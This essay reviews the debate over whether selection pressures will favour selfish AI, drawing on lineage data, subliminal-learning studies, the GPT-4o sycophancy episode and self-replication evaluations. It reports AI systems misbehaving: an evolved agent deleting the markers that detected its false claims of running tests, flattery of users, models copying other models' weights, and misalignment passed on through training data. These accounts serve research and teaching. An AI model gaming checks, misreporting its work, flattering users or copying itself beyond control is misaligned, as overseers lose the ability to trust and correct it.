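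Boudry also doubts that current models really deceive people. In his view, a model given a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would do, because it learned from human fiction and conversation. When companies find such behaviour, they retrain the model, which penalises deceit. But retraining penalises only the deceit that someone finds. And an AI imitating a rogue can do damage if it has access to a company's computers, whether or not it intends to.

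Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He accepts that they would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Well-behaved AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

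He also mentions the obvious exception that our ancestors drove many large animals to extinction. He considers this a special case because the animals were unintelligent, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people. So his optimism depends on the domesticated AIs staying loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism in the summer, together with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious harm. They also argue that breeding can fail because people can test only how a complex AI behaves, and may miss rare disasters.

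The arithmetic supports the claim that testing can miss rare disasters. If an AI fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, it has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. A million uses would then produce roughly 100 failures. But testing any complicated machine has this problem, whether or not evolution is involved.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves. They concede that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could make an ecosystem possible.

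In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution has downsides too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also repeats that dog breeders could judge dogs only by their behaviour. That worked because a bad dog can bite only a few people before its owner finds out, whereas a widely used AI could fail in many places at once.

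In practice, they disagree less than the tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special caution. The two sides still dispute whether ordinary AI development is close enough to the danger to need urgent new rules.

### Selection pressure in "AI Survival Stories"

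In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use selection pressure for a different purpose. They consider four ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building it, or humanity might ban the research. If it is built, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

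One objection is that an AI might be indifferent to us and so have no reason to destroy us. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that there would be "strong selection pressure" to design AIs that aren't indifferent. Companies want AI workers that pursue long-term goals for particular people, and the authors expect such AIs to come into conflict with other people.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts that companies won't want indifferent AIs but denies that this is bad news. The argument also depends on the claim that powerful AIs which aren't indifferent to us will destroy us, which Svarc sees no reason to believe. States also favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. If companies have an incentive to avoid indifferent AIs, they should have a much stronger one to avoid AIs that want to destroy us.

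Svarc is right that the argument has a gap, because anyone who appeals to selection pressure has to consider every pressure, including those that favour safety. The objection applies to Hendrycks too. But an incentive to avoid murderous AIs works only if buyers can recognise them. Nobody would knowingly choose such an AI, so the danger comes from traits that buyers can't see, or from useful traits that become dangerous in combination.

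"Selection pressure" here also means little more than that companies will design what they can sell, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. Calling this "selection pressure" makes the prediction sound like a biological finding, but the evidence for it has to come from economics.

### Is training a kind of natural selection?

Some machine-learning researchers object to comparing AI with evolved creatures at all. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, for example, argue that engineers have much finer control over an AI than evolution had over the human brain, because they can read every number in a neural network and adjust it directly.

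The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each of a model's numbers would affect its errors. Suppose a model has a single number, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². When *w* is 1, the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so the method raises *w*. Moving by a quarter of the slope takes *w* to 2 and cuts the error to 1. Natural selection makes no such calculation. Variants might arise at 0.9 and 1.1, and the one at 1.1 would leave more copies. In a model with billions of numbers, gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all of them at once, while most random changes do nothing or make the model worse.

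Models in training don't compete to outlast one another. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training methods, and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. Drexler adds that one AI product may briefly use dozens of specialised models, so there may be no lasting individual with an interest in surviving.

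Boudry concludes that a chatbot's lies can't serve its own interests. He argues that a moth's disguise helps its genes spread, but that nothing about a chatbot's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because if flattering lies keep customers subscribed and the company builds its next model on the popular one, the lies do affect what spreads. Each conversation has a tiny effect, but a popular model has millions of them.

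The difference between training and evolution is a good reason not to assume that a newly trained model has an animal's instincts. It is a weaker objection to Hendrycks, whose argument is mainly about which models companies keep, copy and imitate after training. Finer control over training would help a careful company remove a harmful trait it had noticed, but would equally help a careless company produce the ruthless agent its customers were willing to pay for.

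### What each side would have to show

In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use in regulation unless someone can measure it. They suggest asking five things about an AI system:

- Can it create new copies of itself or start new instances?
- Do its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions?
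- Can it produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging models?
- Do rewards, market success or escape from controls favour some variants?
- Can it act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computers?

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules would help regulators see an ecosystem of agents forming. They would do less about ordinary competition, because companies can copy their best-selling systems even if those systems can't copy themselves.

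To make his case about the market, Hendrycks would have to show that a particular trait, such as hiding mistakes from users, both harms people and helps models spread. He would also have to show that later models inherit it faster than developers remove it. Müller and his colleagues need evidence that AIs become harder to control as breeders select for ability, even when the breeders also select for obedience.

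Boudry and Friederich would have to show that the people selecting AIs can detect dangerous traits and have reason to reject them, even when the harm falls on someone else. Their argument also requires human control to last as AIs take over more of the work of designing and testing their successors. Pedigree records could help settle both disputes. Hendrycks would have the evidence he needs if a harmful trait kept becoming more common along the most successful lines of descent, despite developers' efforts to remove it. If the trait instead kept disappearing soon after developers found it, the comparison with dogs would be much more plausible.

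## Whether selection is visible among present AI systems

Rough records of ancestry already exist for models that anyone can download. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, lets developers name the model they started from. The most common kind of recorded descendant is a fine-tune, an existing model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and drew their family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own. The longest lines run to nearly 40 generations.

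Some models also have far more descendants than others. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tunes and about 120 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes of the same model), so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. A few popular models must therefore have more than a thousand fine-tunes each, while most models have none. But long lineages are rare. Only 21 percent of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent, and 6 percent have a recorded great-grandparent. Selection usually needs many generations to build up a trait in small steps, and most of these fine-tunes are only one generation from an original model.

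### Which way traits drift

Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, which list things like the licence, the languages and the task. They didn't test how the models behave. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random, but the descriptions of sibling models were more like each other than like their parent's.

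Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child changed one trait in ten at random, it would share 90 percent of its traits with its parent but only about 81 percent with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction.

| Trait | Usual change from parent to child | Strength of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
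| Licence | From restrictive terms to more open ones | 15% of children differ from their parent, and 84% of the changes fit one ordering |
| Task | From basic processing to generating text or images, then to classification | 23% differ, and 95% of the changes fit one ordering |
| Languages | From many to a few, usually including English | Original models list many languages, their descendants often only one or a handful |
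| Documentation | Shorter and more automated | Children's documents are about half as long, and about 30% contain phrases such as "automatically generated" |

If the changes had no direction, the best ordering would fit only about half of them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that "environmental pressures", such as demand for products in English, cause the trends. In the Price equation, however, a change between parent and child counts as transmission bias rather than selection. To find selection, we would need to know whether models with open licences, for example, have more children than models with restrictive ones. The drift mostly reflects people altering models to suit their own purposes, and some of it may come from software that fills in the descriptions.

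The licence result still gives reason to doubt that safety rules will carry over from a model to its descendants. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a version of the model to pass on the terms. When a descendant of Gemma has a different licence, it is most often one with no such restrictions.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same records to trace one ability, working with images as well as text. Among fine-tunes with this ability, 94.5 percent had a parent that also had it. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generating models gained it. A single model was the parent in 28 percent of the cases where one image-and-text model descended from another.

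This looks like strong inheritance combined with very unequal success. But about 60 percent of the models that can read images have no recorded parent, which suggests that developers often introduced the ability by building something new. Cebrian compares the pattern to a founder effect in biology, in which a trait becomes common because the few individuals that started a population happened to have it, even if it gives no advantage. The ability to read images presumably did attract users, but the family trees alone can't show that.

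The records also have large gaps. Many related models have no recorded link, and the leading commercial models aren't on the site. It may become possible to fill some of these gaps. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested ways of identifying the original model in each of 16 families, with 176 models in total. Reliable methods of this kind would help regulators check the pedigrees that Rana and Singh want developers to keep.

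### What passes from one model to the next

A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned, so it usually keeps most of its parent's behaviour. Safety is a partial exception. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that models can lose their safety training when someone fine-tunes them on harmless material, and that techniques for learning new things without forgetting old ones largely prevent this. So safety can decline from parent to child even if nobody selects against it, and a developer who wants to keep it has to take steps to preserve it.

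Models can also inherit traits from text that other models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls continue lists of numbers, then deleted everything except the numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists came to prefer owls too. Students of a misaligned teacher also picked up some of its misalignment. In these experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model or from closely matched ones.

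A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *u* + *v*, and its answer to a certain number puzzle is 2*u* − *v*. Owl training raises both numbers to 1 in the teacher, so the teacher's answer to the puzzle is 1, while the untrained student's is 0. Gradient descent moves the student towards the teacher's answer, and a small step might take *u* to 0.2 and *v* to −0.1. The student's liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.1, although the puzzle had nothing to do with owls. The same training might not change the liking for owls in a model with a different starting point.

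In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait could survive through successive generations of such students. They trained each generation on the previous one's numbers, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same model. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students in 56 percent of their answers, and the tenth generation in 21 percent. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

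Each model in this experiment had exactly one successor, so there was no selection. After the first generation, the rate fell by about 10 percent per step on average. A trait that declined at this speed would need an advantage of roughly 11 percent in spreading to hold steady. The decline may often be faster, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lines for having teachers whose output mostly passed the filter.

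They also found that a trait can persist without showing. When they removed the standard instructions that the model receives before a conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity still showed traces of the owl training, though, and the original model mentioned owls when they added the difference between the two models' activity to its own. A safety test in the wrong setting could therefore miss an inherited trait. The researchers knew what to look for and had the original teachers for comparison, but an inspector would often lack these advantages.

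Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, and not when they retrained the whole model. The effect also depended heavily on the instructions. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also produces the effect, but the company doesn't disclose how the service works, so it is hard to say how far the LoRA explanation extends.

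Ordinary language can also carry hidden traits, though not reliably. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrased sentences instead of numbers, and two of five animal preferences passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect apparently brittle but notes that the choice of training data can also transmit hidden traits. Vo and colleagues mention work in which a trait passed this way between models of different designs.

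A company that trains its next model on its last one's output is probably more exposed to hidden inheritance than one that trains on a rival's output, because its own models are more likely to share a starting point. But a trait that appears openly in the text can pass to the next model without a hidden signal. Vo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roe and others repeatedly fine-tuned models on text that displayed one of seven traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse. Models can therefore inherit traits through text, but much is lost in the process, and selection would have to make up for that loss.

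### Flattery and attachment

The clearest case of users favouring a harmful trait is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had started rewarding the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update.

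User approval favoured flattery twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The conflict resembles the one in El and Zou's experiment, except that it involved a real audience.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI made a bad product decision and then corrected it. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. It also promised to block future launches over problems like flattery, even when user trials looked good. By Boudry's standard this was ordinary domestication, since OpenAI controlled which version survived.

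The rival explanation accounts better for the reversal, but user approval helps to explain why OpenAI needed one. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The change was also easy to notice because it was sudden and embarrassing. If flattery rose slightly with each of twenty updates, users might prefer every new version to the last, and nobody would notice. A single withdrawn update can't show a trend in either direction, but researchers could look for one by measuring flattery in successive models from several companies and checking whether the more flattering models gained users.

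Users' attachment to GPT-4o later kept the model available for longer. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. The company restored it for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

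Users' attachment to the old model delayed its shutdown by about six months, much as Hendrycks expected it might, but didn't prevent it. The change to GPT-5 may matter more in the long run. After users complained, the company gave GPT-5 some of the old model's manner, which is one way a popular trait can outlive the model that had it. Warmth is different from flattery, though, and people may have good reasons to want it.

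Many people could form such attachments. In a survey for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33 percent of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many people described withdrawal symptoms. These posts are evidence of dependence among heavy users, but they don't show that companions that create more dependence keep more customers.

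### Evolution on purpose

Some developers use mutation and selection deliberately. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to computer programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Google said one evolved program freed 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing power and another cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve evolves the programs, not the models that write them, and people decide what the test measures.

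The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to evolving AI agents, because it changes the agents' own code. Its developers reported that the share of programming problems its best agent could solve rose from 20 to 50 percent over 80 rounds.

They also used it to try to stop agents from claiming to have run software tests that they had never run. Some versions improved, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect false claims. This agent did well because the test measured the wrong thing, without anyone having to give it a wish to deceive. The developers found the trick by looking through the record of changes, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders can catch such faults, but the case also shows how quickly selection can produce an agent that exploits a gap in a breeder's test.

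### Can AI systems reproduce without permission?

In both of those systems, nothing reproduces unless people run the program. An AI that could copy itself onto other computers would remove that control and make an ecosystem scenario possible. The UK AI Security Institute has measured some of the skills this would take, using 11 tasks from a set of 20. The success rate rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025.

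The UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication use simplified tasks in a closed environment, often with imitations of outside services. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It says the tests can give evidence that a model lacks a necessary skill, but it doesn't claim that a model that passed them all could copy itself from start to finish.

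If copying took five steps and an AI had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all five only 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed 59 percent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an AI might be able to try again, but steady progress on individual steps could still make success at the whole task rise rapidly. The newest models in these results date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

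As of its December 2025 report, the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. That finding is less reassuring now, because models have since copied other models' weights in the peer-preservation experiments. However, those experiments were tests, and what the models did falls well short of a model spreading by itself.

Even an AI that spread successfully wouldn't evolve if all its copies stayed identical. Fine-tuning and rewritten instructions could make the copies differ, and attempts to remove copies could be one source of selection.

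## Other courses and how teachers and reviewers received the material

Students' interpretation of this evidence depends a good deal on where they study. Some teachers present natural selection as a reason to expect selfish AIs, and others present it as one risk factor among several. Many course outlines don't mention it.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety offered a free online course on Hendrycks's textbook. According to the center's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024), students would spend nine weeks on reading and discussion and then four weeks on their own project, which could be a critique of claims they disagreed with. The organisers listed game theory, bargaining and evolutionary theory among the features that set the course apart.

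The first weekly meeting was for introductions. That left eight meetings for the material, and the textbook has eight chapters. If each chapter got a week, collective action took up an eighth of the taught course. Students had two to three hours a week for reading, so the evolution section would get 20 to 30 minutes, based on its share of the pages.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, devotes a whole course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, to problems among many agents. The foundation advertised an eight-week run from 6 July to 28 August 2026, at about five hours a week.

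BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety, offers several shorter courses. Its recommended starting point, AGI Strategy, takes 25 hours. An older version gave 45 minutes to "Steering the race to AGI". The readings for that section, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, included "It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically". Students could also choose to spend 85 minutes on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people might lose influence little by little as AI takes over their work. This idea is close to Hendrycks's autonomous economy.

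The newer outline in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* opens with a unit on the race, which includes "Competition and coordination problems" and a response to the Hugging Face break-in. A later unit covers proposals to pace AI development. The outline of BlueDot's more technical course, shown with *The technical challenge with AI*, has six units, and none is about groups of agents.

The other large free textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), has nine chapters. Its writers put its length at more than 600 pages on a page of the funding site Manifund, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*. They treat competitive pressure as something that makes every other risk worse, and discuss it alongside those risks instead of giving it a chapter.

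Among university courses, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) has the most detailed public schedule. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught it in 13 sessions. The session closest to Hendrycks's chapter covered military AI and surveillance, including the risk of escalation.

We can't tell from headings everything that teachers discuss in class, so the times in the table are rough minimums.

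| Course or textbook | Time on competition or groups of agents | Place of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2024 | About one taught week in eight | Last main topic in the collective action chapter |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | The whole course | About 40 minutes of required reading on selection among AIs, plus work on how cooperation evolves |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy, older version | 45 minutes in 25 hours, plus the optional topic | Not in the headings |
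| BlueDot Impact, technical course | No unit | Not in the headings |
| Grey and colleagues | Parts of the chapters on risks, strategies and governance | Not in the chapter outlines |
| Harvard, 2025 | Part of one session in 13 | Not in the session titles |

Barak did consider the subject. When he asked for advice on the course in *Call for suggestions*, his list of ways AI could go wrong included an arms race. The *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) explains that he chose to focus on measurement and scale because researchers can usually improve what they can measure. He mentions complex interactions among people and AIs as one reason safety is hard to measure. Evolutionary pressure fits poorly with a focus on measurement, since nobody has yet measured how strongly it favours any harmful trait.

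Course headings can mislead. None of the four topics in Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) is about races or groups of agents, but one guest lecturer was Robert Trager, who helped build the model of openness between racing states. A Stanford course (2025) concentrated on interpretability, robustness and evaluations. MIT's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student-run reading group organized by MAIA, begins with forecasts of AI progress and then spends separate weeks on two forms of the alignment problem.

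In February 2026, Mahler Revsine presented Hendrycks's 2023 paper to a Johns Hopkins group on deep learning in genomics. That audience should be well placed to judge the paper's comparison with natural selection, but one talk is evidence only that somebody found the paper worth discussing.

### Teaching selfishness and cooperation

The first goal in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?* is for students to explain why alignment may not be enough when many agents interact. Hendrycks starts from the same claim.

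Students reach his own argument in the second of eight sections, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' goals partly overlap and partly conflict. The foundation concedes that current language models are accommodating and not very strategic, but thinks this will change. The claim that they are accommodating already looks dated, since the newer models in the CoopEval experiments nearly always defected in games played once.

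The foundation then assigns 15 minutes of the 2023 paper, up to the heading "Argument Structure". Students read Hendrycks's warning but stop before he explains how his premises fit together, and well before his remedies. The section includes no reply to him. One of its goals is for students to discuss why AI agents might become more selfish, but no goal covers why they might not.

An earlier exercise is a better introduction to selection. Students read about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran a small office shop. They identify behaviour that was unusual for a shopkeeper and predict how Claude would change if the researchers trained it to do better. To answer, they have to think about who is doing the selecting and what that person wants. The foundation adds that companies have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. This argument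 for expecting tougher AIs doesn't depend on blind evolution, and it would withstand most of Boudry and Friederich's objections.

In the third section, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, students learn that game theory suits a few high-stakes encounters, while the theory of complex systems may suit huge numbers of small ones. The section also has 80 minutes of required reading on four risk factors, of which about 25 minutes cover selection, judging by page counts.

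In the fourth section, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, students play "Evolution of Trust", Nicky Case's interactive version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which successful strategies spread. They then work out which features of the environment determined the winner. That question also suits Axelrod's tournaments, where tit-for-tat succeeded partly because of which other strategies were entered.

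The same section introduces opponent shaping, which means choosing your moves for their effect on what the other player learns. Suppose two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If they go together, the one who prefers that composer gets 2 and the other gets 1. The Stravinsky fan knows the friend learns by trial and error, so the fan chooses Stravinsky every time. The friend then gets 0 for choosing Bach and 1 for choosing Stravinsky, so the friend soon learns to choose Stravinsky.

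The fan gains because the friend adapts and the fan doesn't. Extortion works the same way against a victim who learns. But the foundation points out that an agent could also use this method to teach others to cooperate, even without control over their design or goals.

In another exercise, students explain why AI companies might not train their agents to dislike unequal outcomes unless they had an agreement or faced outside pressure. Students who understand the Prisoner's Dilemma should be able to answer.

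The Cooperative AI Foundation's fifth section, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, covers contracts, mediators, social norms and identity systems for AI agents. A reliable identity would let others avoid an agent with a bad record, which would help with models that change their names or behaviour. Students also read parts of Vallinder and Hughes's paper on reputation. In its introduction, the foundation tells them that agents running on Claude learned to reward others for past generosity, but it doesn't mention the runs and models in which this failed.

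Three of the eight sections in the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum are mainly about ways to improve cooperation, and another is about how such efforts can backfire. Hendrycks's chapter is much stronger on how cooperation fails than on how people have repaired it. The foundation's students also have to apply ideas to new cases more often, though the curriculum is still a trial version, according to *How to Engage with the Curriculum*.

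### Selection as one risk factor among seven

Much of the foundation's required reading comes from its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which offers the main alternative to Hendrycks's framework. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, begin with miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the three kinds of failure described earlier. They also list seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. Private information, for example, can confuse agents that share a goal or lead rivals into conflict.

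| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble | Closest material in Hendrycks's book |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so bargains fail or one deceives another | Private information as a cause of war |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group | The chapter on complex systems |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of people who deploy and use agents, favours bad behaviour | The section on evolutionary pressures |
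| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | Flash wars |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make rash ones | Commitment problems |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | The chapter on complex systems |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new weaknesses | No section of its own |

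Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures to include deliberate choices by people, so a student can study the problem without deciding whether AI development is more like natural selection or selective breeding. They also include undesirable dispositions that come from human data. For instance, a model might be vengeful because it learned from vengeful people, even if vengeful models had never spread faster than others. In such a case, Hendrycks's argument could easily lead a student to look for a competitive advantage that isn't there.

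If the pricing agents of three shops all keep their prices high, a student using this framework would call that collusion and then look for the cause. The shop owners may have kept whichever versions earned the most, which would be selection. Or all three agents may be copies of one model that makes the same choices everywhere, which Hammond and colleagues discuss under network effects. To tell these apart, an investigator could check which versions the owners had dropped, or replace one agent with a different model. A student who mainly remembered the end of Hendrycks's chapter might simply assume the cause was selection.

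The framework also has drawbacks: its categories overlap, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and its list of seven factors gives students little idea which matters most. They mostly leave out the benefits of having many agents, and they have no section on companies racing to build AI, a topic central to Hendrycks's chapter. His students also work through payoff tables that let them predict when cooperation will fail.

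The two would work well together, with Hendrycks's chapter supplying the theory and Hammond and colleagues' report, *Multi-Agent Risks*, the checklist. The textbook's website, AI Safety Book, now encourages this to some extent by listing the report as further reading, alongside the 2023 paper. BlueDot Impact's unit *Cooperative AI* instead pairs the report with Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper on programs that read each other's code. The unit's resources take 100 minutes, and none of their titles mentions evolution.

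### The review questions on selfishness

On the textbook's website, AI Safety Book, the chapter summary is worded much more cautiously than the review questions. According to the summary, generalized Darwinism "may also provide a useful lens" on how people could lose control of AI.

One of them asks why natural selection might promote selfish AI behaviour. In its model answer, the Center for AI Safety accepts that individual organisms may be altruistic in some conditions, such as when helping relatives. It then claims that the relevant level for AI systems is information, which has no similar mechanism, so natural selection "will tend to produce selfish behaviour".

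This answer equates selfish information with selfish behaviour, although the worker bee in the chapter shows that one can occur without the other. It also omits the main dispute between Boudry and Friederich on one side and Müller and colleagues on the other, which is about how much control people have over what spreads. Either side could object that a student would get full marks without thinking about who does the selecting.

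A teacher could fix this quite easily by asking students to describe one market in which customers' choices would favour an honest AI and another in which they would favour a dishonest one, and to explain the difference. A good answer would probably mention whether customers can detect the dishonesty and whether it harms them or other people. Teachers could also assign Cowen's short post or one of Boudry's essays with the 2023 paper without adding much reading time.

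### Praise for the book and evidence about students

The printed book opens with three endorsements. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, praises its clear account of the coordination problems that society will need to solve. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, recommends it for understanding the complexities of AI risk. Barak calls it the most comprehensive case that AI poses catastrophic risks, and says it is worth reading "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments".

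These are endorsements rather than reviews, and publishers choose whom to ask and which replies to print, so favourable ones tell us little about what most teachers think. Barak's is the most informative because it allows for disagreement with the book's arguments, though he doesn't say which ones. He values the book for covering both the technical and social sides of the subject. His Harvard schedule doesn't list Hendrycks's book or 2023 paper among its readings, although he had not yet chosen the readings for some sessions.

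The sharpest criticism has been of the 2023 paper, and only some of it applies to the textbook. The textbook partly meets Cowen's request for a formal model, since it includes plenty of game theory and the Price equation, but it lacks a model of how buyers would select AIs. His complaint about anecdotes applies more fully. The imaginary foxes that stop sharing in a famine illustrate how selfishness could spread, but a teacher could just as easily invent foxes that survive by sharing. Boudry and Friederich's objection about blind selection applies most clearly to the review questions.

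The praise and this criticism can both be right, since a book can cover its field unusually well and still teach one disputed argument too confidently. Hendrycks says in his introduction that he doesn't intend the book as the definitive guide to AI risk. In keeping with that, a teacher could use the chapter's game theory and bargaining theory mostly unchanged and present the evolution section as one side of a debate.

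There is much less evidence about what students learn. The Center for AI Safety's announcement gives no enrolment figure. One BlueDot page reports more than 5,000 professionals trained since 2022, while BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports more than 10,000 people. The two pages may count different groups or date from different times.

In Harvard's 2025 course, 44 of 65 students filled in the evaluation. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent. The average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant urges other universities to offer something similar. These students seem to have liked a course with very little on collective action, so we can't tell from their ratings whether more of it would help.

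In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a student who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course for treating incentives and coordination failures as "the real drivers". This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the topic can appeal to people who will never train a model.

A fairly simple study could measure what students learn, as distinct from how satisfied they are. One group could read Hendrycks's chapter and another *Multi-Agent Risks*. Both groups could then explain the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and say whether selection caused it and what evidence would change their minds. If the first group blamed selection more often without giving better reasons, teachers would know that the chapter's ending needed more balance.
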